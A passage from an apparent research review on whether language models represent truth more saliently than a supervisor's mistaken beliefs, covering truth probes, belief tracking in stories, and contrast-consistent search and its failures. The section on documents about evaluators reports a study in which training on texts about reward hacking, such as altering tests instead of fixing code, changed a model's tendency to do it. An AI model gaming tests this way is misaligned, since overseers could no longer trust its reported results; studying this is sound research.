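| Random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
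| Predictable from a digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

Between the correct solution and the wrong answer that the training data would have used, a 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability, so the bottom row doesn't mean that the models preferred the errors they had seen. The model also gave some probability to other wrong answers, possibly because it was less confident about the correct one.

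When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At four to one, they preferred it in 90%.

In one exception to the main result, models assigned 55.6% of the probability to correct solutions when the alternatives followed a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov, the paper's sole author, could not explain this exception, and withdrew several earlier claims after running better controls. The paper measures the probability that models assign to solutions and does not probe for a truth feature.

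Real text also differs from these datasets in that errors often have consequences later, which may help a network reject a consistent error. Where errors have no such consequences, the experiments give little reason to expect pretraining to favour truth over a supervisor's misconceptions, because those are seldom random.

### Truth probes during and after pretraining

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how well probes read truth from several modern models. They took facts from a large database, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and made a false version of each by substituting an answer that was true of someone else. They tested the probes on kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, such as birthplaces or political parties.

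They also tested checkpoints of OLMo-3, an openly released family of models with several stages of pretraining. They trained each probe on a million labelled statements. The table shows each probe's error (1 minus AUROC), so lower is better.

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 | 0.286 (10,000 steps) | 0.177 (15,000 steps) |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | Not tested |
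| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

The 7B model's error almost halves between the early checkpoint and the end of stage 1, and later pretraining cuts both models' error by roughly another 30%. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, brings a smaller improvement. With a million labels, almost all of this smaller improvement comes from supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

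Post-training helps more when labels are scarce, which matters for salience. With 1,000 labels, it lowered the error from 0.21 to 0.14–0.16 for the 7B model and from 0.15 to 0.10–0.11 for the 32B model. Some of this improvement may have little to do with truth, because Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message, a format that post-trained models have been trained on more.

Model size matters even more. Wu and Wei used a larger probe that reads every layer on seven Qwen2.5 base models, and counted how many labels it needed to get halfway from chance to its best error. The probe needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and about 240 on the largest, which has 72 billion. By this measure, truth is far more salient in large models. But they did not probe for a supervisor's opinions, which could become more salient just as quickly as models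 grow.

### Negation, new topics and question answering

A probe that detects truth should also work on statements containing the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested published methods for reading truth from activations, including CCS, which uses no labels, and a method trained with labels. Probes that worked on ordinary statements often failed on negated versions of similar ones. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but "Paris is not in France" incorrectly must be detecting something other than truth.

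Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this failure in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in the activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but its sign reverses when a statement is negated.

Suppose one direction adds 1 to a probe's score for true statements and subtracts 1 for false ones. The other adds or subtracts 2 in the same way, but its sign reverses when a statement is negated. Without negation, true statements score 1 + 2 = 3 and false ones score −3, so the probe is always right. With negation, true statements score 1 − 2 = −1 and false ones score 1, so it is always wrong. If the probe's training data include negated statements, it can learn to rely on the direction that does not reverse.

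Later evidence, including Laubrock's near-perfect probes, suggests that negation is not a fundamental obstacle. Wu and Wei's data, split by relation, also shows that a truth probe can work on new kinds of fact, at least when it is trained on many labels.

Question answering is a harder case. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes for detecting a model's mistakes depended partly on their training dataset. A probe that detects wrong answers to one set of questions may therefore do worse on another.

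Levinstein and Herrmann also made the conceptual objection that even a probe that handles negation perfectly could be detecting another property that matches truth on the test statements, such as whether most people believe them. They left open whether language models have beliefs, because tracking the truth could help a model predict text.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found some evidence that models have something like beliefs. They asked models 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three subjects, including whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They used some of a model's answers to infer a single number representing its degree of belief, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. Less capable models were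 much less predictable. This makes it reasonable to speak of a capable model's beliefs, but those beliefs could still be about what experts think.

### Truth or well-informed opinion

On most statements in these tests, educated opinion matches the truth. If a test had 500 true and 500 false statements and educated people misjudged ten of each, a probe that followed their opinion perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.98 for truth, or an error of 0.02. That is better than any OLMo-3 probe in the table, so even a very accurate truth probe could be following opinion.

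Obscure facts rule out some of the alternatives to a truth feature. Few educated people know which branch of the US armed forces Bruce Darnell served in, so a feature for an ordinary annotator's beliefs could not sort many of Wu and Wei's statements into true and false. A feature for what a reference work would say could sort most of them, because the labels came from a database. The false statements use answers taken from facts about other people rather than popular mistakes, so they seldom distinguish truth from what anyone believes.

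*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) separates truth from plausibility more directly. The researchers gave models labelled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly on this test.

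As pretraining continued, models switched back and forth on this test between following truth and following plausibility. They should have improved if pretraining made truth steadily more salient than plausibility. But a particular supervisor wouldn't always give the answer that sounds most plausible. An astronomer, for example, would get the question about Mercury right.

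## How well models represent what a particular person believes

Whether a base model could pick up a supervisor's judgment as easily as truth depends partly on how well it represents the beliefs of people, who may be named characters, people in general, or the actual labeller. A named character is someone in the text, such as a barista in a short story, whose beliefs a reader can work out from the plot. People in general hold the opinions that are common on the web, including common mistakes. The actual labeller is the supervisor, whom the text usually does not mention. Most experiments use named characters, because a researcher who chooses the story knows exactly what the character believes.

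### Stories with a mistaken character

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to predict whether a statement was true in a story and whether a character believed it. The stories came from BigToM, a collection that tests whether models can follow what characters know. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The paper added a statement to the end of each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and recorded the activations of every attention head (a small unit that moves information between tokens) at the last token.

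The best head predicted the facts with 97.8% accuracy and the character's beliefs with 78.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Many heads predicted the facts, but most did no better than chance on beliefs. The stories in which Noor misses the swap are the most informative, because she rejects every true statement and accepts every false one. The best belief probe was right 76.2% of the time on these stories, whereas a probe that followed the facts would always have been wrong.

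Still, 78.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of a belief feature than it looks. Noor believes a statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she missed the swap. If a head only represented separately whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap, a linear probe would add the two with fixed weights and get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against this baseline, and all ten beat it, but only by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

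To test whether Mistral uses this information, researchers shifted the activations of 16 attention heads in various directions while it answered two-option questions about what characters believed.

| Direction of the shift | Right when the character saw the change | Right when the character missed it | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
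| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered as if the character knew about the change. Strengthening the character's belief had no effect, but weakening the facts helped, so the facts seem to have been overriding the belief. Steering along the most effective direction doubled the accuracy on false beliefs. However, that direction may not represent belief, since the same statements can be identified by whether they are false and the character missed the change.

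The same method helped DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat less, mostly exchanging one kind of error for another. The model's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true beliefs, and it got both versions right only 38% of the time, up from 37%.

### The same test on base models

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, including base models. Probes could generally decode the facts of a story from the earliest layers, but the character's beliefs only from the middle layers onwards. Belief probes were more accurate on larger models and on post-trained ones, and post-training helped small models most. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so the belief probes were not just memorising their training data.

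However, the belief representations were fragile. Changes that did not affect a story's meaning, such as adding ten random tokens to the statement, could make the probes less accurate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that the representation of facts is fairly stable, while the representation of other people's beliefs shifts with the wording. Results for beliefs are better in models that also process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in such models accurately captured the protagonist's perspective.

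A base model also seems to learn the facts of a scene before it learns what the characters believe. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models on short passages. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model passes if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge".

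The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size. OLMo-2 13B, which was trained on far more text, learned to identify where an object was at the start and end of a story earlier in training, and more reliably, than it learned to predict where a mistaken character would look. By the end of the main stage of pretraining, it did better than chance on false beliefs only when the sentence contained "thinks". Without that word, it did worse than chance, usually predicting that the character would look where the object actually was.

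The word "thinks" also made OLMo-2 13B more likely to choose the old location, the garage, even when David had watched Marta move the wine. The model still favoured the garage after "Marta thinks", although Marta had moved the wine herself. So the model may seem to track a person's beliefs partly because it tends to predict a mistaken belief after "thinks". That tendency alone would not let a model predict which mistakes a particular supervisor makes.

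### Switching between belief and fact

Base models do much better when the text states both the belief and the fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." After a few solved examples, three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters correctly gave the colour Anna believed 90–98% of the time and the real colour 97–100% of the time. When the passage ended with "The cup is", without specifying belief or reality, every model they tested gave the real colour 75–100% of the time.

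They looked for the source of this separation by copying a small part of a model's activations from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changed. At the word where the model stores the colour, the same part of the activations controlled answers about both Anna's belief and the facts. A part chosen to change answers about Anna's belief was 87–95% as effective at changing answers about the facts.

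The model represented the difference between belief and fact at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues replaced the activations there with ones from a passage about someone's belief that a different object was a different colour. The model's answer about the cup switched from red to blue, the colour Anna believed it was, and never to the colour in the other passage. So the copied activations made the model answer with the belief but did not determine what the belief was. When they removed this part of the activations from OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about beliefs fell from 96% to zero. Removing the corresponding part for facts cut correct answers about facts from 100% to 2%.

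As in the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, both answers are available and the model selects one, so fine-tuning might only have to change which one it selects. But Anna's belief is written in the passage, so the model only has to look it up. Statements in a typical fine-tuning set don't mention what the labeller thinks, so they are more like the prompt "The cup is", which doesn't name a believer and which the models complete with the facts.

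The models can also work out a belief from what a character saw. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters a character had watched, the model's answer about the character's belief changed in about 99% of cases. This ability appeared as models grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. The model looks back at the action the character saw, an account that Steele and colleagues take from *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). But a labeller's views on the Great Wall depend on years of reading and conversation that the prompt doesn't describe.

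### When the speaker states a false belief

Post-trained models sometimes fail to acknowledge a belief even when the speaker has just stated it. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, on 13 tasks about belief, knowledge and fact. For these tasks, they wrote 500 true statements from ten fields, such as law and medicine, and altered each slightly to make a false version. Their simplest test of belief has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes whether p is true or false.

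When a user said they believed a claim p and then asked whether they believed it, the models answered correctly 92.1% of the time if p was true but only 54.4% of the time if it was false. For example, after a user said they believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o answered that it couldn't be determined whether the user believed this. When someone else held the false belief, as in "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", accuracy was 80.7%.

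Another of the examples suggests that the models' own information, rather than truth, is salient enough to override the speaker's view. A user told GPT-4o that they believed Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. They had, but the news was more recent than GPT-4o's training data, and the model, relying on outdated information, failed to confirm the belief.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that the models did not consistently apply the rule that a person can believe something false but cannot know it. The models verified true statements with 92.1% accuracy in tasks with cues such as "I know" and 85.7% in tasks without them. A speaker's confidence can therefore affect what a model accepts as true, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that truth simply overrides the speaker.

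Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested more closely how a claim's truth affects whether models recognize a speaker's belief about it. They gave the same statements to ten newer post-trained models and varied how the speaker expressed the belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and the models were about 15 points better at confirming the doubt when the claim was false.

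The reversal is consistent with the models checking facts. They were more likely to agree that a person held a view when the view was correct, whether the person believed a true claim or doubted a false one. Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that either required the models to check the claim or forbade them to. The table gives accuracy on false claims.

| The speaker's words | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
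|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence of instruction recovered much of the lost accuracy. The models could still identify what the speaker believed, but they often answered whether the claim was true instead. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked the facts in 43% of answers. On false claims, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

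When a prompt mentions both a claim and someone's belief in it, these models tend to respond to whether the claim is true rather than whether the person believes it. By the prompting measure, truth (or what the model treats as true) is more salient than the stated belief. It is much less clear that pretraining is responsible, because nearly all of these models had been through post-training, in which developers reward assistants for giving accurate information and correcting users' mistakes. That would also explain why the models did worse with "I" than with "James", since assistants are expected to correct the user but not James. Steele and colleagues' base models showed no comparable trouble, answering questions about Anna's false belief correctly at least 90% of the time, though they were given solved examples and much simpler facts.

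### What people in general believe

Older models, by contrast, often repeated popular misconceptions when a question invited them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues expected this for false answers learned from human text, because a better predictor should reproduce them more faithfully. If the models had simply lacked the facts, larger ones should have done better, because they had learned more. The target here is a loose group of people who share a mistake, rather than a named character or a labeller. In these models, common opinion was often more salient to a prompt than the truth.

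These results are from 2021 and cover GPT-2, GPT-3 and their contemporaries, so they may not describe current models. They also depend on the prompt. A question about an old superstition, asked without context, resembles web pages where people repeat the superstition. The persona account in the previous section would explain the false answers as the result of the model's prediction of who is speaking. The model might also represent the true answer without using it.

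Some evidence suggests that models represent common opinion and truth separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models playing roles, including people from past eras. One probe separated statements that people of an era believed from statements the paper classed as false for that era. Its direction was almost at right angles to that of a truth probe, so the two probes measured different properties. Of the findings covered here, this is the closest to a feature for a supervisor's judgment, though it concerns the beliefs of people in general.

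A near-right angle between the two directions is not strong evidence about which concept is easier to learn, because activations have thousands of dimensions and unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles. The result shows that the two properties differ, but not how many labels are needed to learn either one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and that beliefs from past eras are falsehoods that sound plausible, unlike the plainly false statements researchers use to train such probes.

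### True, or true according to the text

A truth probe's output for a statement can depend on the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) measured this with three probing methods on four language models. Each test paired a statement with a context that supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. For example, a probe should rate "Mill Bridge was open on Monday" as less likely to be true after "Every bridge in town closed on Monday", but a sentence about the price of bread should not change the rating.

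The probes responded to relevant contexts, but irrelevant ones also moved statements considerably along the truth direction. In a further experiment, the researchers shifted the activations for a premise along this direction, and related statements moved too. The model was apparently using its estimate of whether the premise was true to judge what followed from it.

A truth probe should be somewhat sensitive to context, because a statement like "Mill Bridge was open on Monday" has no truth value until the town and the date are specified. Context becomes a problem when a text asserts something false about the real world. If a probe marks "Whales are fish" as true after a passage that classifies whales as fish, it is tracking what is true according to the text. A probe for real-world truth should still mark the statement as false. The two kinds of probe give the same scores on isolated statements,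 and most of the truth probes in the previous section were tested on such statements.

The story experiments have the same ambiguity, because the narrator is the only source for what is true in a story. When Zhu and colleagues label a statement about Noor's pitcher "true", they mean that the narrator says so. They are therefore comparing what the narrator asserts (97.8%) with what a character believes (78.3%). The same applies to the position of Marta's wine and the colour of Anna's cup. These results are good evidence that models follow a reliable narrator more easily than a mistaken character.

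The results on these stories are much weaker evidence that truth is more salient than the supervisor's judgment, because a supervisor who writes labels is more like the narrator than like Noor. Both the supervisor and the narrator make assertions, and nothing in the training data contradicts the supervisor's labels. A model that had learned "true according to whoever wrote this" would do well on the stories but would also repeat the supervisor's mistakes. To distinguish truth from the writer's judgment, an experiment needs a narrator who is wrong about the real world, and statements that the model can check against what it learned in pretraining.

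### Documents about evaluators

Fine-tuning examples rarely describe the labeller, so any information a base model has about that person must come from pretraining. Ordinary pretraining text contains little about one labeller's private misconceptions, but adding documents about them might change that.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether descriptions of a behaviour can change how a model behaves. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for example by altering the tests for a program instead of fixing the program. The training documents discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to do this, but did not demonstrate it. Training on such documents could make reward hacking either more or less common. The model apparently used information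 from its training text that was not in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

The corpus could therefore plausibly make the supervisor more salient. A model trained on many accounts of how evaluators assign scores might more readily infer that an evaluator produced a set of labels, and predict that evaluator's answers. The experiment only partly supports this argument, because the documents described what Claude does. The model may have learned to play a character called Claude who cheats, or one who doesn't, without learning anything more about the people who grade it. A model can also reward hack without representing anyone's beliefs, because a program's tests can contain errors that don't match what any person believes.

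A closer test would add documents about one labeller's misconceptions to one model's pretraining text but not another's. Researchers would then fine-tune both models on the same faulty labels from that labeller and compare how many labels it takes before each one repeats the labeller's mistakes on new questions.

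## Searching for truth without labels and finding a character's opinion

Labels contain the supervisor's mistakes, so one way to avoid learning them is to search for truth without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS also tests salience, because a search without labels tends to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations.

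CCS relies on the logical constraint that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to satisfy this constraint.

### How the search works

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair of two texts, the question followed by "Yes" and the question followed by "No". A researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at each text's last token.

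The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. The last word is easy to detect but doesn't show which text is true, so CCS tries to remove its effect by normalisation. It averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts.

A linear probe then converts each normalised activation x into a probability, p = σ(θ·x + b), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is, training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over n pairs:

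L = (1/n) Σ { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]² }

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. The confidence term alone would not be enough either, because a probe could satisfy it by giving every text a probability of zero.

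As an example with invented numbers, consider the question "Is 91 a prime number?" Suppose that "Yes" texts score 5.0 on average along the probe's direction and "No" texts score 2.0. The "Yes" text about 91 scores 3.6 and the "No" text scores 2.85, so the false text has the higher score before normalisation. Subtracting the averages leaves −1.4 and 0.85, which σ converts (with b = 0) to p⁺ ≈ 0.2 and p⁻ ≈ 0.7. The consistency term is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. CCS then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get 0.25, which is below 0.5, so its answer is "No".

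| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the truth | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| Follows a supervisor who thinks 91 is prime | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |

The loss rules out the bottom two probes but is the same for the top two. It also stays the same if a probe reverses all its answers, and CCS therefore cannot tell which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the test labels and reported the higher accuracy, so CCS could never score below 50%.

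They also described a way to choose the sign without labels. If a probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group that the probe puts this combined claim in is the false one. In practice, a supervisor's labels would usually be enough, because the supervisor only has to be right more often than wrong.

### Accuracy and misleading prompts

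Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. It leaves out the sixth, T0, because T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Burns and colleagues adjusted the prompting results so that each model gave both answers equally often.

| Model | Prompting | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained with labels |
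|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS beat prompting by four percentage points on average, closing about a quarter of the gap to a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for prompting. But on GPT-J, which is closest to a modern base model, it reached only 61.7%.

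Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature. The top principal component of the differences within contrast pairs did almost as well as CCS, which suggests that truth accounts for much of the variation in those differences. CCS sometimes worked with a single contrast pair, and a probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets.

However, none of these tests compared truth with a competing feature. On the film reviews, for example, a feature that represents a sensible reader's judgment would have scored just as well.

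Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This cut UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. For the other models, prompted accuracy changed by about three points at most. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the absurd ones may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to give false answers. Since hardly anyone believes the absurd answers, the experiment provides little evidence about a supervisor with ordinary misconceptions.

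### How many features behave like truth

Burns thought CCS might find a person's view instead of the truth. Outside the paper, he guessed that current models represent roughly "what a human would say is true". He guessed that more capable models might also represent what they themselves take to be true, in which case CCS could find either feature.

Burns argued that telling the two apart would take little extra information, because a model would regularly use only a few features that behave like truth. Knowing whether a statement is true often helps a model predict text, as does knowing whether people think it is true. Knowing whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it seldom helps unless the text mentions him. A researcher could therefore run CCS repeatedly, requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and choose from the resulting list. Choosing between two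 features takes one bit of information. Burns imagined a researcher would need one to three bits, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 features, would not make much difference.

He also suggested a way to choose between features without labels. On questions that a model can answer but people cannot, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own view should give probabilities near 0 or 1. This works when people know that they don't know the answer. But on the Great Wall question, a feature for a mistaken person's opinion would give a probability as close to 0 or 1 as a truth feature would.

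One reader objected that there could be far more of these features. If a model stored each fact along its own direction, a researcher could reverse any subset of the facts and still have a feature that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation. Three facts would allow 2³ = 8 such features, and 100 would allow 2¹⁰⁰. The reader doubted that real models store facts this way, but thought they might store facts in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, and that these groups could be combined in many ways. Another participant replied that a network's size limits how many distinct features it can compute.

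Choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ features takes only 100 bits, so the number of features is less of an obstacle than getting the right bits. If the bits come from labels, each one requires a question on which the remaining features disagree, and a person who knows its answer.

Another reader questioned whether doing without labels makes much difference. If truth is simple enough for CCS to find, and training favours simple solutions, then models should also learn honest answers easily from labels. With or without labels, the outcome depends on whether reporting the truth is simpler than giving whatever answer achieves a low loss. This reader thought that reporting the truth is more likely than not to be simpler, at least until some time after models surpass people.

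### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss with answers that repeat h.

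A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. Subtracting both of a probe's probabilities for a question from 1 reverses its answer. In the example about 91, this changes 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3. The consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would rise, because it is low only when one of the probabilities is near 0, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that is also low when one is near 1. With that correction, the loss does not change. Any of a probe's answers can be reversed this way, so every possible set of answers can be produced by a probe with the same loss as the original.

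The proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to compute the same functions from a real model's activations. Which of the available features CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

Evidence also suggests that the consistency term does little in practice. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, agreed on more answers than expected of two independent methods with the same accuracies. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) tested the loss with terms removed and found that one term is necessary, but for a different reason than Burns and colleagues gave. The paper replaces the CCS objective with a linear problem.

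### Banana and shed

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds when truth is not the only prominent feature it could detect. They used three models: Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each experiment, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also used principal component analysis and k-means, which sorts activations into two groups of nearby points.

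In the first experiment, contrast pairs presented a film review as either positive or negative. The researchers randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the pairs and "Shed" to the end of the other half. On Chinchilla, every label-free method fell to about 50% accuracy at judging the reviews. Principal component analysis and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many of the CCS probes did so perfectly. The added words had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, although some of its CCS probes still classified by them.

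The added words' effect is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models represent each combination of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana", along its own direction. The gap between the "positive" and "negative" texts can then depend on the added word, but normalisation removes only the average gap.

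Suppose the gap averages 3 for "Banana" pairs and 1 for "Shed" pairs, and the review's real sentiment adds or subtracts 0.5.

| Pair | Gap | Minus the overall average (2) | Minus the average for its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, positive review | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Banana, negative review | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed, positive review | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shed, negative review | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

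After ordinary normalisation, the sign of the gap depends on the added word. Subtracting a separate average for each word makes the sign depend on the review instead.

Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation makes the second kind of correction without anyone specifying which words to look for. It averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalises each group separately. The average should not reveal which text in the pair is true, so the grouping should preserve information about truth. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and the accuracy of the top principal component from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

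### Alice's stated opinion

In their next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used opinions, which are more common in real datasets than "Banana" at the end of every other question. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added Alice's opinion, chosen at random, and the question "What do you think?" The two possible answers, "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative", formed the contrast pair.

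On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, it had to be stated several times, possibly because fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to it. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the right answer was present in the activations but less prominent than Alice's opinion.

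However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. When Alice thinks a review is positive, one text in the pair repeats the word "positive" and the other contradicts it. A feature that detects this repetition would predict Alice's opinion perfectly without representing what anybody believes.

Another ambiguity in the prompt is that "I think it is positive" can be a true statement about the speaker even if the review is negative. If everyone copies Alice, a speaker who has just heard her say the review is positive probably does think so.

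Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion cut the accuracy of CCS on the reviews to 56%, but they report that her opinion influenced only a few probes. A probe can therefore fail to find the truth without finding a character's opinion instead. Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS to 77%, but raised that of the top principal component only from 68% to 69%.

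### An opinion the model has to work out

A supervisor's opinion is not usually written beside each question. Farquhar and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one. They used short texts about companies, albums, animals and other topics, and gave two possible topics for each text. In the prompt's solved examples, a character named Alice chose the correct topic except when it was a company. According to the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and avoids saying "company". The prompt ended with a new text and Alice's choice of one of its two topics.

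On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies but performed fairly well on other topics. The other label-free methods stayed accurate on companies. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high throughout. On T5-11B, the CCS probes seem mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company.

Alice resembles a real supervisor in that she is usually right and her wrong answers are predictable, but she gives those answers on purpose, knowing that the text is about a company. The statements in the contrast pair are also about what Alice says, so "Alice says 'Choice 1'" is true whenever she says "Choice 1", even if that choice is wrong. A perfect truth probe might therefore follow her answers.

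Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on Mistral-7B. Most of their CCS probes gave the correct topic, and none consistently gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. They suspect that Mistral is too small to represent her opinion as prominently as Chinchilla does. But prompted answers from Mistral and two other models changed a great deal:

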